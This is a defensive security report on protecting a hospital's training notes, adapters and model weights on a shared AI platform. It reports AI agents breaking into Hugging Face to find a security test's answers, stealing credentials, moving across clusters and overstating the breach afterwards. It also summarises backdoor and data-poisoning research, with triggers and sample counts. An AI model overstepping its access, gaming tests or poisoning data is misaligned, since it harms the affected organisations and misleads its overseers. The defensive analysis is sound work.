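Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms, and treats physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigations. This position is reasonable for customers who trust the operator to guard its building, but much less helpful for those who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator.

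Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, can't fix the memory encryption in current chips. Other measures can reduce the risk:

- The hospital can accept reports only from particular processors that it knows are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues describe this as stricter than checking that a machine belongs to a known cloud.
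- A draft submitted to the IETF would tie the CPU, virtual machine and GPU reports together cryptographically. Intel (2026) already offers a service that checks CPU and GPU reports in one procedure. This should make it harder to borrow another machine's GPU report, but someone with a stolen CPU signing key could probably forge the connection too.

Software attacks need a separate defense. Gu and colleagues cite research published between 2022 and 2026 on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. Operators have to fix these flaws with firmware and microcode updates, and the hospital's policy should reject machines that lack the updates.

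Confidential computing is still worth using against most insiders, who can log in to a server but can't attach hardware to its memory. It is weak protection if the operator itself is hostile. If the hospital considers that a realistic threat, it should run the model on its own machines.

### What remains exposed

The operator still carries every encrypted message, so it can see when the hospital sends a note, roughly how long the note is and how long the answer takes. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed GPU timers and profiling tools to limit such leaks, but the operator can still time network traffic itself. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from what their system defends against. The hospital can hide much of the timing and length information by padding notes to a few standard lengths and sending them in the daily batch. A shared GPU can also reveal one tenant's activity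 to others.

Flawed code inside the protected area is more dangerous, because everything there is decrypted. A mistake in how the program reads a request could let an attacker run code that can access the notes and weights. The attestation report may still look normal, since it covers the approved program as it started, including its bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every library the program doesn't need. They also warn against releasing keys to a program in debug mode, where an attacker can watch it run.

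The operator can also switch the machine off, because confidential computing doesn't protect availability. It also doesn't protect copies elsewhere, such as an unencrypted backup of the adapter or a billing code already in the accounts.

Encryption also does not change what the model reveals. If the adapter has memorized a patient's history and repeats it in an answer, whoever sent the request can read it.

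## Protecting raw records and training sets

A trusted execution environment protects the hospital's notes only while a program is working on them. The notes spend far more time in storage, first as uploaded files and then in a training set. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of guidance from agencies in eight countries, says that organizations often keep training data in one place so that training jobs can retrieve them efficiently. The hospital should keep the uploaded files and the training set in separate encrypted folders, each with its own list of users. It rates both high for confidentiality and so could easily store them together, but they have different writers, readers and lifetimes.

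| | Raw records | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Names, free text, files in several formats | Cleaned notes with billing codes |
| Writers | The hospital's record system | One build job, after a person approves |
| Readers | Parsing and cleaning programs, a few staff | Training jobs |
| How often programs read it | Once or twice | Several times in every training run |
| Lifetime on the platform | Until staff accept the cleaned version, plus 30 days | As long as any adapter trained on it is in use |
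| Main dangers | A malicious file, or a leak of names | Theft of all the notes at once, or altered labels |

Programs that open raw files are the most likely to be given a malicious one, so they shouldn't have access to the training set. Training jobs don't need patients' names, so they shouldn't be able to read the raw store. With separate stores and accounts, an attacker who takes over one kind of program gets only the data that program handles.

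The hospital can delete the platform's copy of the raw notes once the cleaned version has passed its checks, because the hospital's own record system still has every original. Staff need the training set for longer, since they may have to find out why an adapter keeps assigning a wrong code.

### Intake and parsing

A new note should pass through these steps before it gets near the training set:

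1. The record system signs each day's notes and uploads them to a quarantine store. Its account can add files there but can't read, change or delete them.
2. A scanner checks the signature, file type and size, and looks for known malware.
3. A parsing worker, a short-lived virtual machine, opens the files and extracts the text. It has no credentials and no network connection.
4. A separate program checks that the output is plain text in the expected form, then moves it to the store where cleaning takes place.
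5. The platform destroys the worker.

The quarantine follows NCSC-NZ's advice to keep outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and move it inward only after automated tests for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The third step matters most because those tests can miss things. Parsers are complicated programs that open files made by others, and some dataset formats can include code. The hospital should refuse those formats and still assume that an attacker will occasionally take over a worker through a bad file. If the worker has no credentials and no network access, the attacker has very little to steal and no way to send it out. The operator also has to block the local address from which programs on many cloud machines can get credentials.

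The worker can still read the other notes in its batch. If one worker parses all 100,000 notes, a single malicious file can expose or alter all of them. If each worker handles one day's intake, the file can affect at most 500 notes. Starting a new virtual machine for every note would reduce that to one, but at five seconds per start, the extra startup time would be about 42 minutes a day.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

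The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were looking for the answers to a security test, began in this part of the pipeline. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused a processing worker to run code. The agents then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and that most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

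The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications its users host), and it verified that its published software was clean. *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary by the security vendor SOC Prime, reports that five of the internal datasets appeared to contain test challenges and solutions. OpenAI first said its models had breached the production database, but Hugging Face later reconstructed the incident and found that network restrictions had kept them out of the main production database.

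The finding about tampering is good news, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes finding no unauthorized package from showing that the intruders had no write access. After a similar break-in, the hospital would want to compare every training record with a signed list instead of relying on the absence of suspicious log entries.

Hugging Face closed the paths through which the code had run, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on what may run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The hospital should ask its operator about weekend cover in particular.

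### Removing identifiers

After parsing, software and staff remove names, addresses and record numbers. Deleting these details can make a note hard to follow. NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies describe an alternative called masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones. The hospital should give a patient the same false name in every note and shift all of that patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the order and spacing of visits. To do this, the software needs a table that links patients to their false names. Anyone who has the table can undo the masking, so the hospital should keep it on its own machines.

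Masking software misses some identifiers. If each of the 100,000 notes contained ten identifiers and the software found 99% of them, about 10,000 would remain in the training set. Free text can also identify a patient without a name, for example by mentioning the bus driver hurt in Saturday's crash.

NCSC-NZ warns that these methods don't prevent attackers from extracting training data, though they can reduce the damage. It suggests using synthetic records, generated from real ones, where the data has to include sensitive content. But it tells organizations to prefer real data, because generating records can introduce bias. A billing model has to handle unusual combinations of illnesses, which a generator may well smooth out. The hospital should therefore use masked real notes and keep the training set's confidentiality rating at high.

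Cleaning is also the time to remove duplicates, since models memorize repeated text more easily. Hashing finds only exact copies, so notes that doctors have pasted and slightly edited require fuzzy matching, which looks for similar text.

### Versions, hashes and short-lived access

A build job combines the cleaned notes into a numbered version that nobody edits afterwards, so corrections go into the next version. Each version has a signed manifest that lists every record's hash, source and label, and the release of the cleaning software used. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 100,000 notes take up only 3.2 MB.

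Before training, the job recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies tell organizations to abort the training run and audit the whole database if a dataset fails this kind of check. They also want each person who changes the data to sign the change. Signatures are important for labels because a hash shows only that a record matches its source. NCSC-NZ notes that a hash can't reveal changes somebody made before publishing the data.

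The training job needs access to one version for a few hours. When it starts, the operator's identity service should give it a credential that can read only that version, works only from that job's machine and expires after an hour unless the job renews it. Four three-hour runs a year need 12 hours of access, and a permanent credential would be valid for 730 times as long. SOC Prime lists long-lived credentials and excessive privileges among the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

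Short-lived access doesn't help much if an attacker takes over the job, because the job copies all 1.6 GB early in its run. The training machine therefore also needs a network that reaches only the data store, the key service and the place where it writes its results.

### Deletion that reaches every copy

If a patient's notes must be deleted, removing them from the current training set leaves copies in quarantine, earlier versions, test sets, the training machine's directories and backups. Saving each version as a complete set of files adds more copies. The hospital can instead store each cleaned note once and have several manifests refer to it. Deleting the stored note then removes it from every version, and a signed deletion entry records why the old manifests no longer match.

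Deleting a patient's notes from backups is harder, because staff can't easily remove one patient from a year-old archive. One solution is to encrypt each patient's notes with a separate key and destroy the key when the notes must be deleted, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. This works only if no backup of the key survives, so backups of the key store should expire within days. The hospital also needs a list of deletions to reapply whenever it restores old data that wasn't encrypted this way.

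Deleting data can conflict with keeping a reliable history. NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies recommend an append-only ledger of changes, in which nobody can rewrite an old entry, but acknowledge that organizations may need to delete older material. The hospital can do both if it keeps only hashes in the ledger and stores the notes elsewhere. The hashes should depend on a secret key, because otherwise an attacker could hash every likely value of a short record, such as a date of birth, and look for a match.

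None of this changes an adapter already trained on the notes. If the hospital retrains every three months and then deletes the old adapter and its checkpoints, the deleted notes stop influencing predictions within about three months.

### How few poisoned records are enough

Data poisoning means adding or changing training records to alter how a model behaves. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers used to express the danger as a share of the training data, which suggested that large training sets were safer.

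Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran every combination three times with different random starting points.

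The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 200; a rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to what the hospital does, gave a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. The tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, so they would probably have passed ordinary accuracy tests.

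250 examples is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complex one might take more. The hospital's base model is also more than five times as large as the largest model in the study. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but the hospital can't rely on that effect because tuning the adapter is its last training step.

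Later studies make it harder to rely on clean data as a remedy. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned models to reply in German to Michael but not to control prompts:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | None | Gemma 3 4B did not learn the behavior |
| About 50,000 or more | None | Gemma 3 4B learned it |
| 400 | 100,000 | Qwen3 8B did not learn it |
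| 500 | 100,000 | Qwen3 8B learned it |
| 1,500 | Up to 400,000 | The highest rate in each run was between 42% and 62% |

Clean data can help a model tell when to use the hidden behavior. Diluting the poisoned examples with clean data did work when there were few of them. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate fell once a training batch contained fewer than one on average. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack on reasoning models succeeded 81% of the time before further fine-tuning on clean data and 80% afterwards.

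### Why write access can matter more than read access

An attacker who can read the training set can steal 100,000 notes, which seriously harms the patients but doesn't affect any later prediction. Write access lets an attacker influence every adapter that the hospital trains on the set. For instance, the attacker might teach an adapter to assign a more expensive code whenever a note contains a certain phrase. The harm could continue for years, and the hospital might never connect it to the data.

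An attacker also needs much less access to write data than to steal it. At 16 kB each, 250 notes amount to 4 MB, or half a day of the hospital's normal intake. An egress limit doesn't help, because the attacker is sending data in.

The hospital should therefore restrict write access more tightly than its equal ratings for confidentiality and integrity might suggest. Labelers should be able to submit changes but not publish a new version, and someone else should check a sample before the build job runs. If 250 of the 100,000 notes are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 22% chance of including at least one, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance. The reviewer still has to recognize a bad note, so it makes sense to check more notes from new sources and from people whose labels changed suddenly.

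### What the NSA, CISA and their partners ask for

*AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies, sets out ten practices. Most of them fit both assets:

| Practice | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Keep a signed, append-only history of each note |
| Verify integrity | Compare hashes after every transfer and before training |
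| Sign revisions | Have whoever changes a label sign it, using a quantum-resistant method |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Process notes in a protected environment |
| Classify data and control access | Give each store its own roles |
| Encrypt | Use AES-256 for storage and current protocols for transfers |
| Store securely | Choose storage that meets the FIPS 140-3 standard |
| Preserve privacy | Consider masking, differential privacy and federated learning |
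| Delete securely | Erase drives before anyone reuses or discards them |
| Reassess risks | Repeat the review as data and threats change |

The guidance also covers data from the web, which would matter to the hospital if it added public medical text. A web dataset may be only a list of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the content at those links. The agencies estimate that controlling enough of some datasets to poison them would cost about $1,000, and in one case $60. Curators should publish a hash of each item so that users can discard anything that has changed.

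The experiments above show that adding clean data is an unreliable way to "outnumber" poisoned samples. The agencies suggest it only when those samples are few, and the hospital won't know how many poisoned notes it has. A backdoor may not change a model's performance until somebody uses the trigger, which limits the usefulness of the agencies' advice that abrupt changes are more likely than slow ones to indicate an attack.

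The deletion advice also covers only whole drives, so it would not help the hospital remove one patient's notes from shared storage that other tenants are still using.

In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded its supply-chain guidance with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US. NCSC-NZ also publishes this text. It refers readers to the 2025 document for general data security, so it supplements that document. Its most useful additions for the hospital are the quarantine step and the warning about what hashes can't show.

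NIST is developing more detailed US controls. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, will adapt the agency's general security controls to AI components, including training and test data. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). Until then, the hospital has to choose its own controls from the general catalog.

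### When several tenants pool their data

If ten hospitals each contribute 100,000 notes to one model, pooling could improve its performance on rare illnesses, but any hospital's mistake can affect all ten. Each hospital should keep its own raw store and remove identifiers before contributing anything. The build job can then read all ten contributions, but no hospital can read another's.

The pool holds a million notes, which makes it a more attractive target for theft but not necessarily harder to poison. 250 notes are only 0.025% of the pool, and an attacker can choose the hospital with the weakest controls. The manifest should record who contributed each note so that the operator can remove one hospital's data if something goes wrong.

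NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different datasets and comparing them. Here, the operator could train one adapter per hospital and look for codes on which one adapter disagrees with the rest. Ordinary test notes won't expose a backdoor unless they contain the trigger. Comparing the adapters' answers on live notes is more likely to expose one, but running all three on every note would take roughly three times as long as running one.

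In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own machines and sends only model updates, which the operator combines. NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies recommend adding secure multi-party computation, methods for calculating a joint result without revealing each party's input. The notes stay at the hospital, but the operator can no longer inspect them for poisoning. Federated learning would suit hospitals that trust one another's data more than they trust the operator.

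Microsoft tells operators to get each tenant's agreement, but a hospital's agreement doesn't establish that its patients agreed too. Some patients may accept the use of their records to train their own hospital's model but not a model that also serves nine other hospitals. Each record therefore needs a field for its permitted uses, and the build job has to check that field for every version.

When a hospital withdraws after training, the operator has to retrain the model without that hospital's notes. If training time grows in proportion to the number of notes, a job that took three hours for one hospital takes about 30 for ten, and 27 after one leaves. Waiting for the next quarterly run avoids an extra run but keeps a model trained on the withdrawn notes in use for up to three months. Before anyone uploads a note, the hospitals should agree on the deadline for retraining, its cost and what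 happens to old copies. If they expect members to come and go, separate adapters on a shared base model are the better choice, because the operator can delete a departing hospital's adapter without retraining the others.

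## Protecting model weights and adapters

The operator can delete a departing hospital's adapter only if it knows where every copy is. Each machine that answers requests holds a usable copy of the weights in memory, and a thief needs only one copy.

Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND (2024), which introduced five security levels for AI developers, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a stolen model might cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The owner can't undo a leak, because nobody can find and delete every copy. According to RAND, a leading model had already leaked for good at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice.

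### Private, published and tuned weights

| | Private base model | Published base model | Hospital's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 140 GB | 140 GB | 66 MB |
| What a thief gains | A model that was costly to train | Nothing new | Possibly parts of patients' notes |
| What else the thief needs | GPUs and the model's code | Not applicable | The base model |
| Main danger | Theft | An altered copy | Theft, or use by another tenant |
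| Who should control the key | The model's owner | Nobody needs one | The hospital |

RAND's security levels exclude published models because guarding particular copies of a public file has no value. They also don't cover the integrity of weights, which the hospital rated high even for a published model, so the hospital can't base its whole plan for protecting weights on RAND.

A stolen adapter is of little use without its base model. If the base model is published, the thief can download it for free. If it is private, extracting notes from the adapter is much harder, unless the platform lets customers upload adapters. The thief could then open an account and run the stolen adapter there.

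Some operators merge an adapter into the base weights so that the model runs slightly faster. The merged model should keep the adapter's confidentiality rating, even though its 140 GB file looks harder to steal than the 66 MB adapter. An intruder on the machine could subtract a published base model from the merged weights and take only the difference, which compresses to about the adapter's original size.

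### Limiting copies and access

The operator should keep few copies of the weights, with one encrypted master copy of each version in a model registry (a catalog of models and their versions). Serving machines should load the weights directly into memory without leaving a file on a local disk. Extra copies often come from routine work, such as converting a model to a smaller number format, packing weights into a container image or saving a program's memory after a crash. RAND warns that a single copy with weaker security can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system.

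Each version of the weights or an adapter should have its own encryption key, which the key service releases only to a server that passes attestation. To withdraw a version, its owner stops releasing the key and has the operator restart every server that already has the key. If the operator restarts servers daily, a withdrawn version is gone from them within a day.

Anyone who can open a command line, notebook or debugger with access to the weights can copy them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bans interactive coding wherever programs can read protected weights. Developers have to test and sign their code before it enters that area. The hospital's staff can usually reproduce a fault outside that area, using a published model and an adapter trained on invented notes.

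Moving weights out of the protected area should require approval from two people. At Anthropic, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

The hospital can enforce the same rule cryptographically by splitting the adapter's key K into two shares:

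share 1 = R, a random string as long as K

share 2 = K ⊕ R

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key K, but share 1 ⊕ share 2 restores it. The shares should go to people on different teams, because if two administrators can reset each other's passwords, either could act as both. The program that recombines the shares also has to run in a protected area, or whoever controls that machine can keep the key.

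The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or impractical. The hospital's choice is easier because it might export its adapter only when it changes operators.

### Signed files that cannot run code

Some model files are programs that run when loaded. Python's pickle format, long common for sharing models, contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. An attacker can add an instruction that copies other tenants' files before the model answers any requests.

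A safetensors file contains a header listing each matrix's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves, so the loader has nothing to execute. The operator should accept only formats of this kind and refuse any Python code that comes with a model, because the loader could otherwise run a malicious script supplied with a harmless weights file.

Signing protects the files from later changes:

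1. After training, a job computes the hash of every file that affects the model's answers, including its settings and the files that split text into tokens. For an adapter, the list also includes the hash of the exact base model it needs.
2. A reviewer tests the model and signs the list. The training job has no access to the signing key, so someone who takes over the job can't approve their own work.
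3. Each server checks the signature and recomputes the hashes as it loads the files. If anything differs, it refuses to start.

If one processor core hashes 2 GB per second, checking the base model takes 70 seconds. Eight cores working on separate parts need about 9 seconds, which fits easily between two hospitals' batches. Checking the adapter takes a few hundredths of a second.

The signature proves who approved the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is harmless. If someone poisoned the training notes and the reviewer's tests didn't include the trigger, the hospital would sign a backdoored adapter.

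### How much time an egress limit buys

The time needed to copy a file through a limited connection is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

Transferring the base model at 10 Mbit/s takes 140 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 10 million = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours. Transferring the adapter, which is 65.5 MB before rounding, takes about 52 seconds.

| Asset | 1 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s |
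|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 140 GB | 13 days | 31 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Base model compressed to 35 GB | 3.2 days | 7.8 hours | 47 minutes |
| Training set, 1.6 GB | 3.6 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Hospital's adapter, 65.5 MB | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds | 5 seconds |

The second row matters because a thief can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with only a modest loss of quality. The operator should therefore set the limit using the compressed size.

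Copying the uncompressed base model at 10 Mbit/s takes 31 hours, but even that delay helps only if somebody notices the attack before the copy is complete. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four days, long enough to copy the model three times at that speed.

The limit does little to protect the adapter, because no responder can stop a theft that takes 52 seconds. The adapter may also contain more about the hospital's patients than anything else on the serving machine. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the protected area, and they call for other controls when it isn't.

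The hospital's billing service meets that condition even for its adapter, provided the operator limits the total data sent each day as well as the speed. The service sends 500 answers a day of up to 100 bytes each, or at most 50 kB. With a budget of 1 MB a day, which leaves room for encryption and status messages, sending out the adapter would take 66 days. About 60 full notes a day could still leave within that budget, so it protects the adapter better than it protects individual patients.

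A chat service has no such margin. If 1,000 users each receive 50 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token, the service sends 200 kB per second, so its normal traffic adds up to the size of an adapter in only five and a half minutes. Its adapters therefore depend on the controls over keys, copies and access.

The operator has to enforce the limit outside the machine it applies to, because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off a limit in the machine's own software. The limit also has to cover backups, logs and shared storage, or the intruder could copy the adapter to a storage folder at full speed and download it from there. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought they would be very useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail and seriously hinder legitimate work.

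### Keeping each request with its own adapter

Giving each of 100 hospitals a separate copy of the base model would take 14 TB of memory. The operator can instead load the base model once and keep 100 adapters next to it, which adds only 6.6 GB. For a request from hospital *i*, each adapted matrix computes:

output = W x + Bᵢ (Aᵢ x)

Here x is the list of numbers representing a token, W is the shared base matrix, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the hospital's two thin matrices. The program calculates W x for a batch of requests together, then uses the index *i* to find each request's adapter and adds that adapter's result.

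The hospitals' separation thus depends on one number per request. If it is wrong, the clerk may get a wrong code, or text that another hospital's adapter memorized from its patients. This could happen in several ways:

- The request names an adapter, and the program doesn't check whether the clerk may use it.
- Two hospitals both call their adapter "billing-v3", and the program looks it up by name alone.
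- The program replaces an adapter in memory while an earlier request still points to the same place.

To prevent this, the platform should bind the request to the adapter before the request reaches the model:

1. The gateway, the program that receives requests, identifies the hospital from the clerk's login and ignores any hospital or adapter named in the request.
2. It looks up the hash of that hospital's current adapter in the registry.
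3. It signs a short-lived ticket containing the hospital, the adapter's hash and the request number.
4. The serving program checks the ticket and loads the adapter with that hash. It keeps the adapter in place until the request is finished, and labels anything it caches with the same hash.
5. The program returns the hash of the adapter it used. The gateway compares it with the ticket before sending the answer to the clerk.

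The last step doesn't catch every mistake, because a faulty program could report one adapter and use another. The operator should therefore also run tests with invented notes. Each hospital trains its adapter to return a unique, harmless code for one of these notes, and the operator sends all the notes in mixed batches. If a code comes back to the wrong hospital, there has been a mix-up. The operator should run the tests under heavy load, when the program replaces adapters most often.

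Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype, running on its live service, to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights. As part of that work, it began signing all tokens passed between its internal systems, which has caught one extremely rare, harmless integrity error. A check that can distinguish one hospital's adapter from another's would be a better safeguard than the serving program's own report.

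If the hospitals take turns on the same GPUs, the keys can provide most of the separation between them. Each hospital's key service releases the key to its adapter only to a virtual machine started for that hospital's batch, and the operator destroys the machine afterwards. A scheduling mistake then stops the batch instead of sending notes through the wrong adapter.

### RAND's five security levels

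Many current plans for protecting weights use RAND's security levels. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably stop and the measures needed to stop them. Higher levels include all the requirements of lower ones.

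| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | A limited number of monitored systems that hold copies |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, output limits enforced by hardware |
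| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, because it assumes a capable attacker will get through some of them.

The levels are expert judgments about what should work, not results from attacks on real systems. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They strongly agreed that confidential computing is valuable, though RAND still considered it unready for production in mid-2024.

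Level 3 is a sensible target for the hospital's adapter. Level 2 doesn't protect against insiders, who are among the people the hospital most wants to keep out. Levels 4 and 5 would require the operator to rebuild much of its data center to stop attackers who have easier ways to get one hospital's records.

### The SL5 standard and Anthropic's egress limits

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, runs a task force to make it possible. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the task force's standard in March 2026. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, so that they can be ready by 2028 or 2029. It assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years.

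The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Each enclave is in one building and runs only approved, signed programs. Sensitive operations on the weights need two people, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the weights can't get out quickly even if every other defense fails and nobody notices. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

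Researchers can use less of the limit by moving programs that need a lot of data into the enclave or by shrinking results before they leave. For example, a program can send only a model's final answer, without the intermediate reasoning. The draft also requires regular tests in which staff try to get data out.

Anthropic has used egress limits since May 2025. It called them "preliminary" and more experimental than most of the 100-plus security controls it introduced at about the same time. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an intruder who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. Setting up the limits also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its network, which improved its ability to detect attacks. An operator would probably get that benefit even if its limit were too high to stop a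 theft.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move weights to isolated networks. In May 2026 it was skeptical that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had run workloads in prototype isolated environments to see how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to start serving models from isolated environments "in the near future". Its public roadmap, which leaves out some security details, gives no figure for the egress limits, so outsiders can't tell how long it would take to steal the weights.

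### What carries over to a shared platform

These designs are for a company that chooses its own staff, programs and network rules. On a shared platform, the operator, the tenants and the base model's owner each make some of those choices.

| Measure in a laboratory's own cluster | On a shared platform |
|---|---|
| Few copies, signed files, two approvals | Work well, with each owner approving exports of its own weights |
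| No interactive access | Works if the operator also gives up its emergency access |
| Egress limit | Needs a separate limit for each tenant, which only the operator can enforce |
| Vetting of staff | The hospital can't vet the operator's employees |
| No outside network connection | Impossible, because clerks send requests from outside |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network mainly for a laboratory that uses its models for internal research, and the public can't reach any part of it. A platform can use the same enclave design but has to leave an opening for requests and answers. For the hospital, that opening can be narrow, because the gateway can accept only a note of limited length and return only a code from the official list with a score. An intruder would then find it hard to hide part of an adapter in the answers. A chat service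 can't restrict its answers this way because it has to return free text.

The laboratory's egress limit also works better because its assets are large. Thiergart and colleagues expect an organization to base the limit on the size of its model. On a shared platform, that would leave the smallest and most personal weights with the least protection. The operator should base each tenant's limit on the size of the smallest adapter the limit is meant to protect.

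Anthropic's 2025 protections don't aim to stop insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. On a shared platform, these insiders may include some of the operator's administrators. The company requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, and its list includes code review by several people, separation between systems, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. The list doesn't mention egress limits, so a hospital should ask for them explicitly in its contract and not assume that a provider hosting a major laboratory's models already has them.

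### The Weight Custody Manifest

The owner of a private base model has the opposite worry when a customer wants to run the model on the customer's own machines. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this case called the Weight Custody Manifest. It keeps the weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the owner has signed (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

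A key broker issues a single-use challenge and releases the key after attestation steps much like those of the hospital's own key service. The steps include GPU evidence only if the owner requires it. The owner can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

This would suit an adapter too, with the hospital as the owner who sets the conditions. A shared format for those conditions could also help the hospital change operators without rewriting its key service. But the public demonstration does little to show how secure the system is. It runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, using made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite has 91 checks, all based on synthetic certificates, and it skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules when it receives the expected kinds of evidence,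 but not that a particular server produces genuine evidence or keeps the key secret.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence than the demo, but it comes from the company promoting the standard, and the release is still a preview for developers. Before using the release, the hospital should repeat the exchange on the machines that will hold its adapter. It should also test changing the approved program, replaying an old challenge and withdrawing access, and confirm that the broker refuses to release the key each time.

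Two limits would remain even if every test passed. OPAQUE acknowledges that the broker can't distinguish a genuine hardware signature from one made with a stolen signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack. Withdrawing access also doesn't affect a copy that someone has already decrypted and taken.

### Credentials in the model registry

In August 2026, attackers began stealing cloud credentials through MLflow, an open-source program that many companies use to track experiments and manage models. It has more than 60 million downloads a month, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

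The flaw was in the part of the model registry that handles webhooks, messages that one program automatically sends to another's web address when something changes. By default, anyone who could reach MLflow's server could use this part without a password. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalog of software flaws, the server checked the address that a user entered for a test message but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could enter an address that passed the check and then redirected the server to the cloud's internal metadata service, which provides credentials to programs on the machine. The server would then return the service's response to the attacker.

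MITRE's entry gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and lists all versions before 3.15.0 as affected. Attacks on cloud servers started within hours after the flaw got its catalog number, so an operator that installs updates monthly would have patched too late.

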